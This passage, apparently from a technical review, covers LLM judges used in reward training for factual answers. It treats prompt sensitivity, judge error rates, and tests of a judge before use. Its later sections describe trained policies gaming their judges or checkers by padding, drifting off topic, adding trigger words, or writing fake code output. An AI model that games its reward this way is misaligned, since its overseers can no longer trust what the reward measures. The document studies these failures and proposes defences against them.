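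GPT-4o's agreement with the human labels averaged a kappa of 0.27 with the researchers' yes-or-no prompts and 0.43 with prompts written by language models. The standard deviation between prompts was about 0.31 for the researchers' prompts and only about 0.05 for the models' prompts. The models' prompts used a narrower vocabulary, which may explain why their results varied less.

Arabzadeh and Clarke conclude that grades are more sensitive to the prompt than yes-or-no labels or pairwise choices. But for the researchers' prompts, the variances they report are lowest for grades with all three judges. The two smaller judges had kappas of about 0.1 or less on grades, however, which left little room for a worse prompt to lower their agreement. The researchers may also have described relevance in different ways, so the experiment may mix paraphrases with changes of criteria.

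Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, isolated the effect of paraphrase better. They gave 25 judges 880 items and asked for four verdicts on each item, two with one wording and two with another. The cost of rewording is

$$\Delta = \text{agreement between wordings} - \text{agreement between repeats of one wording}$$

The subtraction matters because a judge's verdicts can vary even when the prompt stays the same. The table shows the loss of agreement in percentage points. Llama 3 8B is a predecessor of the judge used in L2RF and CURE, and Llama 3.3 70B extracts and checks claims during L2RF's training.

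| Task | Average judge | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 | 33.2 | 22.0 |
| Decide whether a statement is correct | 5.7 | 11.4 | 4.8 |
| Choose the better of two answers | 4.5 | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 | 7.2 | 4.6 |

The averages leave out judges whose own verdicts were often inconsistent, because those judges had less agreement to lose and could look more stable than they were. After allowing for similarities between models from the same company, only the losses on coherence and correctness were clearly above two points, the smallest loss that Bellibatlu and colleagues consider important in practice. Nobody independently checked that the paired instructions meant the same thing, so part of the loss may reflect real differences in meaning.

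Llama 3 8B gave the same verdict on a statement's correctness 99.8% of the time when the prompt was identical, but 88.4% of the time when it was reworded. Testing a judge by repeating the same prompt can therefore make it look more dependable than it is.

Other judges are less consistent even without rewording. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran 50 comparisons of the same two answers for each of 29 questions, using two OpenAI models. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority. The order of the answers also varied, so position bias may explain some of the disagreement. At temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness from the choice of words, the rates were 2.8% and 7.9%.

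Yagubyan also tried a second template on ten questions, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. But Yagubyan didn't run a second set of trials with the first template as a control, so close verdicts might have changed even with the same template. The second template also added step-by-step instructions, so it was more than a paraphrase.

Even a prompt's tone can change the verdict. In *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, Zhang and Li (2026) kept the criteria identical and varied the tone of the surrounding text from rude to very deferential. Most of the eight judges changed little. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was more lenient than the human assessors, became stricter at both extremes, and its agreement with them (kappa) rose from 0.43 to 0.48. Zhang and Li interpret this as a shift in leniency rather than better judgement, since the same shift would have lowered agreement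 with more lenient assessors. The judges' rankings of passages changed less than their absolute scores, so a shift in leniency matters most where a threshold turns scores into a pass or a fail, as in CURE's gate.

### Moving an exception and changing a criterion

A judge's verdict should stay the same when its prompt is paraphrased and change when the criterion changes. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested both expectations in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, using judges that decide whether an AI agent's actions comply with a written safety policy. Three annotators confirmed that each rewrite meant to be equivalent preserved the policy's scope, exceptions, burden of proof and three other properties. To test the effect of a new criterion, Weng and colleagues compared a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks.

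| Judge | Changed when the prompt was identical | Extra changes after replacing words | Extra changes after moving exceptions | Changed from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | −0.6 | 2.7 | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 1.1 | 6.4 | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 0.6 | 9.1 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 5.8 | 6.6 | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −1.5 | −0.8 | 59.0% |

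The extra changes are in percentage points above the rate at which verdicts change between runs of identical prompts. Loosening the policy changed 516 verdicts, all but one from unsafe to safe, so the judges clearly responded to its content. But four of the five judges also changed some verdicts when the exceptions moved from inside the rules to a separate section at the front. The largest model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no such effect. CURE's verifiability prompt has its exceptions inside the criteria, so even gathering them into one list could change its judge's verdicts.

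A judge's verdict can also stay the same when a change to the prompt should alter it. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed the criterion for medical answers and left the answers unchanged. Their judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for answers from Gemma and 32.2% for answers from Llama.

Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been right. For example, an answer that gives no dose fails both "recommends a low dose" and "recommends a high dose". But Bagaria and colleagues also kept the criterion fixed and compared an answer written to meet it with one written to violate it, and the verdict differed in only 37.7% of pairs. Small judges may therefore miss real differences in both the criteria and the answers, and CURE's judge is about the same size.

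### Longer definitions and worked examples

More detailed instructions don't always help. Majer and Šnajder (2024), in *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*, turned the guidelines for human annotators into prompts of increasing length. The shortest asked only whether a sentence contained a factual claim. Longer ones added definitions and principles, and the longest added examples. The table shows F1 scores on sentences from US governors' speeches (PoliClaim) and presidential debates (ClaimBuster). F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a judge misses factual claims or labels other sentences as claims.

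| Prompt | GPT-4, speeches | Llama 3 8B, speeches | GPT-4, debates | Llama 3 8B, debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 0.844 | 0.812 | 0.833 | 0.677 |
| With detailed definitions | 0.541 | 0.712 | 0.908 | 0.742 |
| With definitions and examples | 0.563 | 0.651 | 0.919 | 0.702 |

Definitions helped on debates but hurt on speeches. All three models in the study misjudged the same 65 sentences from the speeches, each time rejecting a sentence that people had accepted. Majer and Šnajder suggest that the guidelines were too restrictive or that the models interpreted them that way. One of the rejected sentences was "We are finally going to fix the darn roads." It would also fail CURE's criteria, because "we" is unclear and the promise has no condition.

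Missing context was part of the problem. When Majer and Šnajder's longest prompt also included the sentences before and after the one being judged, Llama's score on speeches rose from 0.651 to 0.803. CURE's verifiability judge never receives neighbouring sentences.

Adding examples to the definitions raised GPT-3.5's score on all three datasets labelled for factual claims but lowered Llama 3 8B's on all three. CURE's judge is a later Llama model of the same size, so this is a good reason to test its prompt without examples, though it doesn't show that they harm the judge.

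### Answer format, explanations and unsure cases

A scale with more points gives a judge more ways to be inconsistent. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the coherence ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss from rewording the prompt fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. A yes-or-no format is steadier, but it can't separate a slightly flawed answer from a useless one.

Comparing two answers can also give a different result from scoring them separately. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that the answer with the higher score often lost the direct comparison. In Yagubyan's experiment, the scores of two competing answers differed on average by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet the judges usually chose a winner. L2RF's relevance prompt requires the judge to choose a winner in every comparison.

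Asking for an explanation first doesn't change the task, but it changes the text that precedes the verdict. More reasoning doesn't guarantee better verdicts. In Zhang and Li's study, one reasoning model wrote 120% more reasoning under rude prompts than under neutral ones, but it agreed least with people under the rude prompts. Some of the rude prompts also discouraged explanations, so tone was not the only difference.

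A rule for unsure cases changes what the judge measures. In *LLMpedia* (2026), a fact-checking judge chooses between "supported", "refuted" and "insufficient", and must choose "insufficient" if the evidence doesn't address the claim. According to the paper, a judge without this rule mistakes missing evidence for contradiction and labels too many claims false. Neither CURE's verifiability prompt nor L2RF's relevance prompt has a rule for unsure cases, so the verdict in those cases depends on the model's own tendencies. Adding "If unsure, answer no" to CURE's prompt would make the judge stricter on the hedged claims that the prompt's criteria handle least clearly.

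### Editing the verifiability prompt

The following predictions come from reading the prompts, not from running them. They assume a judge that follows the text exactly, which real judges may not do.

Removing the exception for conditional claims from CURE's prompt requires changing three criteria and both gold examples. If someone deleted only the criterion on conditional scenarios, if-then claims should still pass. The criterion on factual statements would still allow speculation when the claim states its condition, the last criterion would still reject only hypotheticals without a stated condition, and both gold examples would still show conditional claims passing.

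| Claim | Original prompt | Gold examples removed | Conditional exception removed everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Harnsey Bridge opened in 1911. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| If more lorries used it, the Harnsey Bridge could revive trade in Oake. | Yes | Yes | No |
| The Harnsey Bridge will revive trade in Oake. | No | No | No |
| If air pressure falls, water boils at a lower temperature. | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
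| The Harnsey Bridge is more suitable for lorries since its repair. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Removing only the gold examples shouldn't change any verdict, because the written rules already cover them. In practice, it might make the judge stricter, since the one remaining example, about obesity and health, has a verdict of "no". The verdict on the claim about boiling water becomes unclear because the prompt accepts present characteristics but doesn't mention general laws, so a new prompt should cover such cases explicitly. The claim about lorries still passes because the exceptions for comparatives remain.

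Removing the exception completely would bring CURE closer to the guidelines that Metropolitansky and Larson gave their annotators, which exclude advice and speculation such as "AI could potentially revolutionize X". It could also change the reward sharply. Suppose 15 of an answer's 20 claims pass the original test, including three speculative if-then claims. Without the exception, the share of verifiable claims would fall from 0.75 to 0.60, below the 0.7 threshold, so Liu and Wang's final reward would be −1 regardless of the answer's accuracy.

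### Editing the relevance prompt

L2RF's relevance judge chooses the answer that "better follows the user's instructions and provides a higher-quality answer". Replacing "provides a higher-quality answer" with "addresses the question" would also require changing a later instruction, which tells the judge to state its criteria for "a high-quality response". The new wording works better as a yes-or-no question about one answer, because the judge would have no good basis for choosing between two answers that both address the question.

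| Request and answer | Original prompt | "Does the answer address the question?" |
|---|---|---|
| When did the bridge open? "The Harnsey Bridge opened in 1913." | May lose to a fuller answer | Yes |
| Tell me the bridge's history. Two sentences about the bridge, then six about stone arches | May win if the judge's own answer is poor | Probably yes |
| Tell me the bridge's history. Eight sentences about stone arches | May beat a one-line apology | No |
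| Tell me the bridge's history. "I have no information about this bridge." | May lose to an invented history | Unclear |

The yes-or-no question is fairer to short answers and stricter about fully irrelevant ones. It may not catch padding, because two relevant sentences could be enough for a yes. The designer could instead ask whether most of the answer helps with the request, and add a rule for honest admissions of ignorance.

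A yes-or-no question would also remove some noise from training, because four equally relevant rollouts would usually get the same score instead of winning and losing at random.

But Chen and colleagues chose a comparison to measure whether the policy has become less helpful than the base model, and the new question would no longer measure that. A rambling, badly organised answer could pass as long as it stayed on the subject. A training run that needs both checks should have a separate prompt for each.

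### One wording, thousands of verdicts

In an evaluation, the model has already written its answers, so the wording of the judge prompt can't affect them. A researcher who doubts the result can reword the prompt and judge the same answers again. In training, L2RF's judge evaluates about 16,000 rollouts with the same instructions, so the policy can learn to write whatever the judge overrates under that wording. Averaging over so many rollouts tends to cancel random errors, but not errors caused by the wording.

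Using several equivalent wordings could reduce this effect. Consider the answer about stone arches that earned 10.6 under CURE's gate if the judge accepted it and −1 otherwise. Suppose one wording wrongly accepts such answers 20% of the time and four others do so 2% of the time. Training with only the first wording gives an expected reward of

$$0.20 \times 10.6 - 0.80 = 1.32$$

which is more than the 0 that the on-topic answer earned. Choosing among all five at random lowers the average acceptance rate to 5.6% and the expected reward to −0.35. The on-topic answer would then earn more.

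The judge should use the same prompt wording for every rollout in a group. Otherwise, one rollout might score higher than another only because its judge prompt was more lenient. Changing the wording can't fix an error that every version shares. For example, five paraphrases of CURE's prompt would all accept speculative if-then claims, because the prompt's rule allows them.

### Testing a judge prompt before use

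The studies above suggest a practical test:

1. *Write down the rule.* Decide how to treat if-then claims, comparatives, partly relevant answers and admissions of ignorance before writing the prompt. Otherwise it will be impossible to tell a judge's error from an unclear instruction.
2. *Label a test set.* Take claims and answers from the policy that will be trained, and have at least two people label them independently. Include plenty of borderline cases, but report them separately from the clear ones. Weng and colleagues took 150 clear and 150 ambiguous cases from their main dataset.
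3. *Write several paraphrases.* Four or five are enough to start. Change the order of the exceptions in at least one, and have people confirm that every version keeps the same rule. An earlier version of *JudgeSense* contained a template that reversed the meaning of yes and no, which made judges look less consistent than they were.
4. *Add a stricter and a looser version.* Verdicts should change in the expected direction, and mainly on the cases that the altered rule covers. If they hardly change, the judge may be ignoring the criteria.
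5. *Repeat every version.* Use the model, temperature and parser planned for training. Three runs give a rough estimate of how often verdicts change by chance. Settling individual close cases takes more. Yagubyan needed 11 runs on average for a majority vote to match the 50-run result 95% of the time.
6. *Report both error rates.* Give false acceptances and false rejections for each wording and each kind of case.
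7. *Check the chosen prompt on new cases.* Picking the best of several wordings on one test set makes its error rates look better than they are.

L2RF's relevance prompt has the judge write a new answer before comparing, so a repeated run changes both that answer and the verdict. The tester should save the judge's answers and have people judge the same pairs of answers. Running the comparison separately on the saved pairs would show how much of the variation comes from the verdict alone.

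The test should also count replies that the parser couldn't read. When Weng and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash, equivalent rewrites of the prompt changed 7.6% of verdicts beyond the normal variation with unreadable replies left out, and 26.6% with each one counted as a change.

A small test set can miss a serious weakness. If a judge wrongly accepts 5 of 100 off-topic answers, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 2% to 11%. In the stone-arch example, drifting off topic increases the reward once that rate exceeds 8.6%, so the result would not show that the prompt is safe to use. Narrowing the margin to about two percentage points either way would take roughly 450 off-topic answers.

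## When a policy learns to exploit the judge

A judge that wrongly accepts 5% of off-topic answers may do little harm in one training run and ruin another, depending largely on which answers it accepts. If it makes these mistakes on answers written in a particular style, the policy can learn that style, whereas it can't learn to cause mistakes that occur at random.

### Random errors weaken the signal

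Suppose an answer deserves a verdict r of 1 or 0, and the judge flips the correct verdict at random with probability e. A good answer then gets 1 with probability 1 − e, and a bad one gets 1 with probability e. The expected reward is

$$(1-e)\,r + e\,(1-r) = (1-2e)\,r + e$$

If the judge gives the wrong verdict with probability e = 0.2, good answers average 0.8 and bad ones 0.2. Good answers score higher on average as long as e is below 0.5. The errors add the same e to every rollout's expected reward, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group average. But they also shrink the gap between good and bad answers from 1 to 0.6, which slows learning. Given one good and one bad answer, this judge ranks them correctly 64% of the time, gives both the same verdict 32% of the time and reverses them 4% of the time.

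Most judges make one kind of mistake more often than the other. If a judge accepts bad answers with probability a and rejects good ones with probability b, the expected reward is a + (1 − a − b)r, where r is the fraction of answers that are good. The factor 1 − a − b is Youden's index, J. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a theoretical analysis of GRPO, the policy improves if J is positive and learns nothing if J is zero. In the earlier test of marking answers, Llama 3.1 8B accepted 19% of wrong answers and rejected 4% of right ones, so its J was 0.77. If it made random errors at those rates as L2RF's relevance judge, the relevance signal would be about a quarter weaker but would still favor relevant answers.

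Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, but they report exceptions. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, although J was 0.4 and the formula therefore predicted only slower learning. L2RF and CURE both train a version of this Llama model.

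The formula also covers only the verdict, not a larger reward that depends on it. In L2RF, random errors only shrink the 0.1 bonus for relevance. In CURE, the verdict acts as a gate on the reward. In the earlier example, drifting into an account of stone arches earned more on average than staying on topic once the judge accepted 8.6% of such answers. Random errors lower that threshold to about 8% because they also make the judge reject some on-topic answers. A gate can therefore reward drifting even when the policy has found no weakness in the judge.

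### How one style takes over

Suppose 30% of a policy's answers are relevant and 70% are off topic, and 5 of every 70 off-topic answers repeat the bridge's name in every sentence. As a rough model of training, each round doubles the weight of every accepted answer and leaves the weight of rejected answers unchanged. The table shows the policy after six rounds with each judge. The judges all start with the same error rate, accepting 5 of every 70 off-topic answers.

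| Off-topic answers the judge accepts | Relevant answers after training | Answers the judge accepts after training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in 70, at random | 95% | 95% |
| Those that repeat the name | 83% | 97% |
| Those that repeat the name, if that habit's weight quadruples each round | 9% | Over 99% |

In the second row, name-repeating answers increase at the same pace as relevant ones and level off at about 14% of the total. By then almost every rollout passes, so the policy has few differences within each group to learn from. In the third row, name-repeating answers increase faster than relevant ones and come to dominate, and this worst run has the highest measured reward.

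A habit might spread faster because it works on every question, while each relevant answer needs different knowledge. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) tested this idea with a tiny model and 64 multiplication problems. The checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer per problem. In one condition the accepted wrong answer was different for each problem, and in another it was the same for all 64. The checker's error rate was the same in both. Wrong answers made up 12.8% of accepted answers before training. Afterwards they made up 2.5% in the first condition and an average of 16.0% in the second.

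The 16.0% varied too much between runs to be a clear increase, but the share rose in all ten runs when the learning rate was three times as high. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the weights that all the problems share. Rejecting a wrong answer on one problem makes it less likely on the others too, but a wrong answer that is accepted on every problem is never suppressed this way. When they gave each problem its own parameters, the difference disappeared. L2RF and CURE use one relevance prompt for all questions, so if the judge favored technical language, for example, a policy could probably exploit that on most of them.

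The damage also depends on what else changes when the policy adopts a style. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals with a checker that accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start and still did most of the arithmetic correctly. Accuracy reached 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation code with made-up output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

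Egashira and colleagues summarise this with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger t. It is the average advantage, under a correct checker, of the set S<sub>t</sub> of answers that contain the trigger:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Common triggers with a negative value led to collapse, and those with a positive value usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative value tended to disappear. If this holds for factuality training, a judge's bias toward dates may do little harm, since good biographies contain many of them. A bias toward general background could do more harm, because answers that drift off topic contain more of it.

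Mistaken rejections did less harm. When one checker rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo repeated English words in a way that made the language detector err. Both models learned the arithmetic later than usual. But a policy can't always avoid mistaken rejections. If a verifiability judge rejected every claim about some subject, training could teach the policy nothing useful about that subject.

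### Cheap judges in medicine, law and finance

These experiments use artificial errors, whereas Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) compared real judges in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions, each with a *rubric*, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer. A judge decided whether the answer met each criterion, and GRPO used the weighted total as the reward. They screened 52 judges and selected 12 to use in training. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored the trained policies and supplied the reference verdicts for measuring each judge's agreement.

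The table shows some results on the hard questions of HealthBench, the test of medical answers. Agreement is an F1 score.

| Training judge | Agreement | Score of the trained 8B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B, the policy's own starting model | 0.76 | Below the untrained model |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | Low, but above the untrained model |

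Averaged over all the test sets, Gemma 4 26B came within 0.010 of the best judge's result, and grading with it cost about 1% as much as grading with the reference models. Plesner and colleagues picked it after seeing the results, so a new project might not choose as well. Their evidence supports the claim that a cheap judge can be good enough, which is narrower than the claim in their title. With LFM2 24B as judge, the smallest policy (1.7B) scored much lower after training than before.

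Of the two judges with an agreement of 0.76, one produced one of the best policies and the other a collapsed one, so agreement on a fixed set of answers didn't show which judge was safe. The failure should concern users of L2RF and CURE, whose judge is also the policy's starting model, but their judge may not fail in the same way. L2RF gives the verdict a small weight, CURE combines it with checked claims, and Plesner and colleagues don't establish why their self-judging run collapsed.

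### A weak judge and a panel

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked a judge's mistakes while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions. The judge was either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical and 76% of scientific criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria the training judge had newly credited and counted how many all three panel members rejected.

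| Result | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| New medical credits the panel rejected | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New scientific credits the panel rejected | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score after medical training | Peaked at 0.293, then fell | 0.316 and still rising at the end |

The percentages could rise even if the policy didn't get better at fooling GPT-4o-mini, because as real improvements run out, mistaken credits make up a larger share of the new credits even if they are no more frequent. The HealthBench scores are better evidence of harm. Between steps 200 and 450, the policy trained with the weak judge lost a quarter of what it had gained, while the reward from that judge kept rising.

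The researchers had GPT-5.4 explain 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit. In about a third of them, the answer met only one of two requirements. In another 21%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. A relevance judge could easily make this second mistake, for instance by accepting an essay on bridges when the prompt asked for the history of one bridge. Both judges made nearly the same mix of mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

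A stronger judge didn't solve every problem. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, panel members preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while relevance fell by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, so the policy gained little by leaving anything out. Plesner and colleagues could not have detected this problem, because they scored the final policies with the same kind of rubric.

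The fall in correctness is less likely to carry over to factuality training, because L2RF and CURE lower the reward for unsupported claims. The falls in relevance and conciseness are more likely to carry over, because extra true statements can raise both rewards. Chen and colleagues' ablation of L2RF showed this pattern when precision rose and the win rate fell. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and the models on their panel may share some blind spots.

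### Faulty rewards beside an exact check

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can compute the correct answer. An access rule allows or blocks an action depending on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. The policy, a 4B model, explains the decision by naming the features that determined it. The program can identify those features by checking all 124,416 combinations of feature values. The true score is an F1 score that falls when the policy names needless features or omits necessary ones.

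The researchers trained the policy for 150 steps with the exact score and with several degraded versions. Before this training, the true score was 0.731.

| Training reward | Flaw | True score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | None | 0.84 and 0.91 (two runs) |
| Sufficiency | Ignores needless features | 0.67 and 0.64 (two runs) |
| Recall only | Ignores needless features | 0.69 |
| Decision only | Ignores the reasons | 0.71 |
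| Random error, 5% per feature | Misreads some features | 0.82 |
| Random error, 15% per feature | Misreads more features | 0.68 and 0.65 (two runs) |
| Claude Haiku as judge | Its own mistakes | 0.87 |

The sufficiency reward measures only whether the named features are enough to determine the decision, so the policy learned to satisfy it by naming almost every feature. In one run, the average number of features rose from 5.1 to 8.6. In the other, the reward was 0.94 when the true score was 0.67. The decision-only reward failed because every rollout soon had the right decision, which left 137 of the 150 steps with no learning signal.

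Random errors also did harm. With a 15% error rate per feature, about 80% of rollouts contained at least one misread feature, and the policy ended below its starting score. Arunkumar and colleagues still find that generous rewards do about 2.3 times as much damage as harsh ones when both rank answers equally badly. That factor is uncertain. In ten further sufficiency runs with other software and models, the harm was always positive but ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, well below the 0.218 of the original experiment.

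A needless feature corresponds to a filler claim, and a reward that doesn't penalize either one encourages more of both. The precision term that Arunkumar and colleagues recommend also applies to factuality training, where it would mean keeping irrelevant claims in the total without giving them credit. The size of the effect does not carry over, because their policy can name at most ten features, while a policy writing a biography can add any number of facts.

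They also recommend testing a reward before training by checking how often it prefers the worse of two answers. The sufficiency reward did so in 21% of pairs. A similar test for L2RF or CURE could use purpose-written padded, vague and off-topic answers. Because it would test the complete reward, it could reveal cases where every verdict is right but the worse answer still scores higher.

Some checkers that accept wrong answers do no visible harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied policies from three model families trained on programming problems whose tests let some faulty programs pass. The share of reward earned by these programs did not grow in any family. Li and colleagues' account may explain why, since a bug that slips past one problem's tests will usually fail on the next problem. A relevance judge's preference for a certain style is less specific to individual prompts.

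Exploitation can also take time to appear. Gupta and Joshi report that when Wang, Hao and colleagues planted biases in a judge, the policies began to exploit those biases after 68 to 478 steps. Amatya and colleagues trained L2RF for only 400 steps, so their run could have ended before any exploitation became visible.

Using a better judge occasionally may help. When Egashira and colleagues used a correct checker on one step in ten, progress was delayed instead of plateauing. They needed a correct checker on every second step to prevent collapse. The policy usually kept the trigger in its answers and learned to combine it with correct work.

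### Paying only for answers without contradictions

Another approach is to change what the policy is rewarded for. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, propose a *binary retrieval-augmented reward*. Before training, they collect up to ten web pages for each question. During training, a retriever selects the passages closest to the policy's answer, and Qwen3-32B compares them with the whole answer in one step. The reward is 0 if Qwen3-32B finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. The policy therefore has no claim extractor to exploit and gets no partial credit for a mostly correct answer.

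They compared this with GRPO using the share of claims that VeriScore judged supported as the reward, without a relevance judge. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's.

| Model | Incorrect claims in long answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| Trained on VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| Trained on the binary reward | 37.5% | 53.9 |

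The VeriScore policy learned to add true but irrelevant information and to make high-level, trivially true statements. The binary reward gives no incentive to pad, because adding true statements to an answer with an error leaves the reward at 0, and adding them to an error-free answer leaves it at 1 while risking a new error. On biographies, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 and 8.6).

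However, the reward itself does not discourage vagueness. "The Harnsey Bridge opened at an important time for the region" contradicts no evidence and earns a reward of 1, as does "I don't know". The reward also favors short answers. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being right, an answer with 20 claims has a 12% chance of being free of errors, compared with 73% for an answer with three claims.

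What restrains the policy is the penalty for drifting away from the original model, known as the KL penalty. The training objective is the reward minus β times a measure of that drift. In theory, the best policy for this objective gives an answer y the probability

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where π<sub>ref</sub> is the original model. Two answers to the same question that both earn 1 keep their original odds. If the original model wrote a detailed correct answer ten times as often as a vague one, so would the trained model. But if it could hardly ever write a detailed answer without an error, most of its acceptable answers were vague or short from the start, and training would make these the norm.

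Real training only approximates this ideal, and the strength of the penalty matters. In an ablation, the policy learned to write brief, uninformative answers at β = 0.001 but not at β = 0.003. The main Qwen3-8B run used the lower value, so a safe setting may depend on the model. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training if any of ten general benchmarks fell by more than 10%. The stable AlpacaEval score is therefore partly due to safeguards outside the reward.

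An off-topic answer can also earn 1, since pages about the Harnsey Bridge are unlikely to contradict statements about garden design. An answer with an invented claim can earn 1 if the pages don't address that claim, and Song and colleagues' annotators found that search results seldom contradict a claim outright. When Chen, Asai and colleagues rewarded the share of claims without a contradiction, the policy produced true but less relevant statements. The all-or-nothing verdict removes the benefit of adding such statements to a flawed answer, but it doesn't require the answer to address the question.

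### Rewarding coverage of known facts

A reward for coverage gives the policy a reason to be specific. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at Baidu first find out what the base model can say correctly. They sample eight answers to each question, extract the claims, check them against Wikipedia and keep the supported ones. After removing duplicates and unimportant items, they have a checklist of facts for that question. During training, a model marks each item as consistent with the policy's answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. With C consistent, X contradicted and M missing items, two parts of the reward are

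$$R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{C}{C+X+M} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{precision}} = \frac{C}{C+X}$$

The checklist doesn't cover every claim an answer might make, so a small model trained on supported and refuted claims scores the truthfulness of each claim in the answer. The average of these scores is the third part of the reward. None of this needs a search during training, so computing a reward takes about 2 seconds instead of VeriScore's 11. Preparing the checklists and the small model is a one-time step that takes 20 hours.

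The ablation on Qwen2.5-14B shows why the method needs both the checklist and the truthfulness model. Here, FActScore is precision on biographies, recall is measured on LongWiki, and the win rate is measured against the untrained model on the Factory benchmark.

| Reward | FActScore | Recall | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.8% | 0.661 | |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 0.678 | 81.5% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 0.369 | 15.3% |
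| Both, with the best weights | 61.2% | 0.681 | 65.5% |

When truthfulness was the only reward, the policy became accurate by saying much less, and its answers usually lost to the untrained model's. Adding the checklist restored the missing facts but made the answers somewhat less accurate.

The checklist also acts as a relevance judgement that the policy can't influence, because the researchers make it before training. But the truthfulness part still rewards true claims on any subject, and the policy could learn to exploit the small model's errors. The checklist is limited to facts that the base model produced in eight attempts and that were confirmed by Wikipedia. It may be nearly empty for questions about obscure people, where L2RF's policy drifted most noticeably.

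### A critic that looks for one error

A fixed judge gives the policy a fixed target, so *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic alongside the policy instead. For each biography the policy writes, the critic names a claim that is probably wrong, and a validator checks it against Wikipedia. If the claim is wrong, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0; otherwise, the rewards are reversed. Both learn from these results through DPO, so the critic can adapt as the policy's mistakes change.

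With Qwen3-8B and biographies of eight sentences, factual precision rose from 0.653 to 0.889. A method that checks every fact, FactTune-FS, reached 0.867 and needed 5.7 times as many checks. The test covered only 50 people. An ablation with the smaller Qwen3-4B shows what each part contributes:

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
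| Critic that keeps learning | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
| Random labels from the validator | 19.8 | 12.8 | 0.607 |

The frozen critic gave the highest precision, but partly because the policy stated fewer facts. With the critic that kept learning, the policy stated more correct facts than before training. Random labels made J zero, and precision ended slightly lower than it began. The policy can therefore still learn to exploit the validator's systematic errors, because the validator is the critic's only source of truth.

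The next table compares the three rewards on the answers about the Harnsey Bridge. For the knowledge-level method, it assumes a checklist of four facts (the designer, the year 1913, the five arches and the road to Oake), a truthfulness model that makes no mistakes, and the best weights from the ablation (a quarter each for recall and precision and a half for truthfulness). It leaves out the smaller terms for style, length and format. For RLAC, it assumes a critic that always finds an error if there is one.

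| Answer | Binary reward | Knowledge-level reward | RLAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the wrong year | 0 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Fuller, with the wrong year | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Padded, with the wrong year | 0 | 0.74 | 0 |
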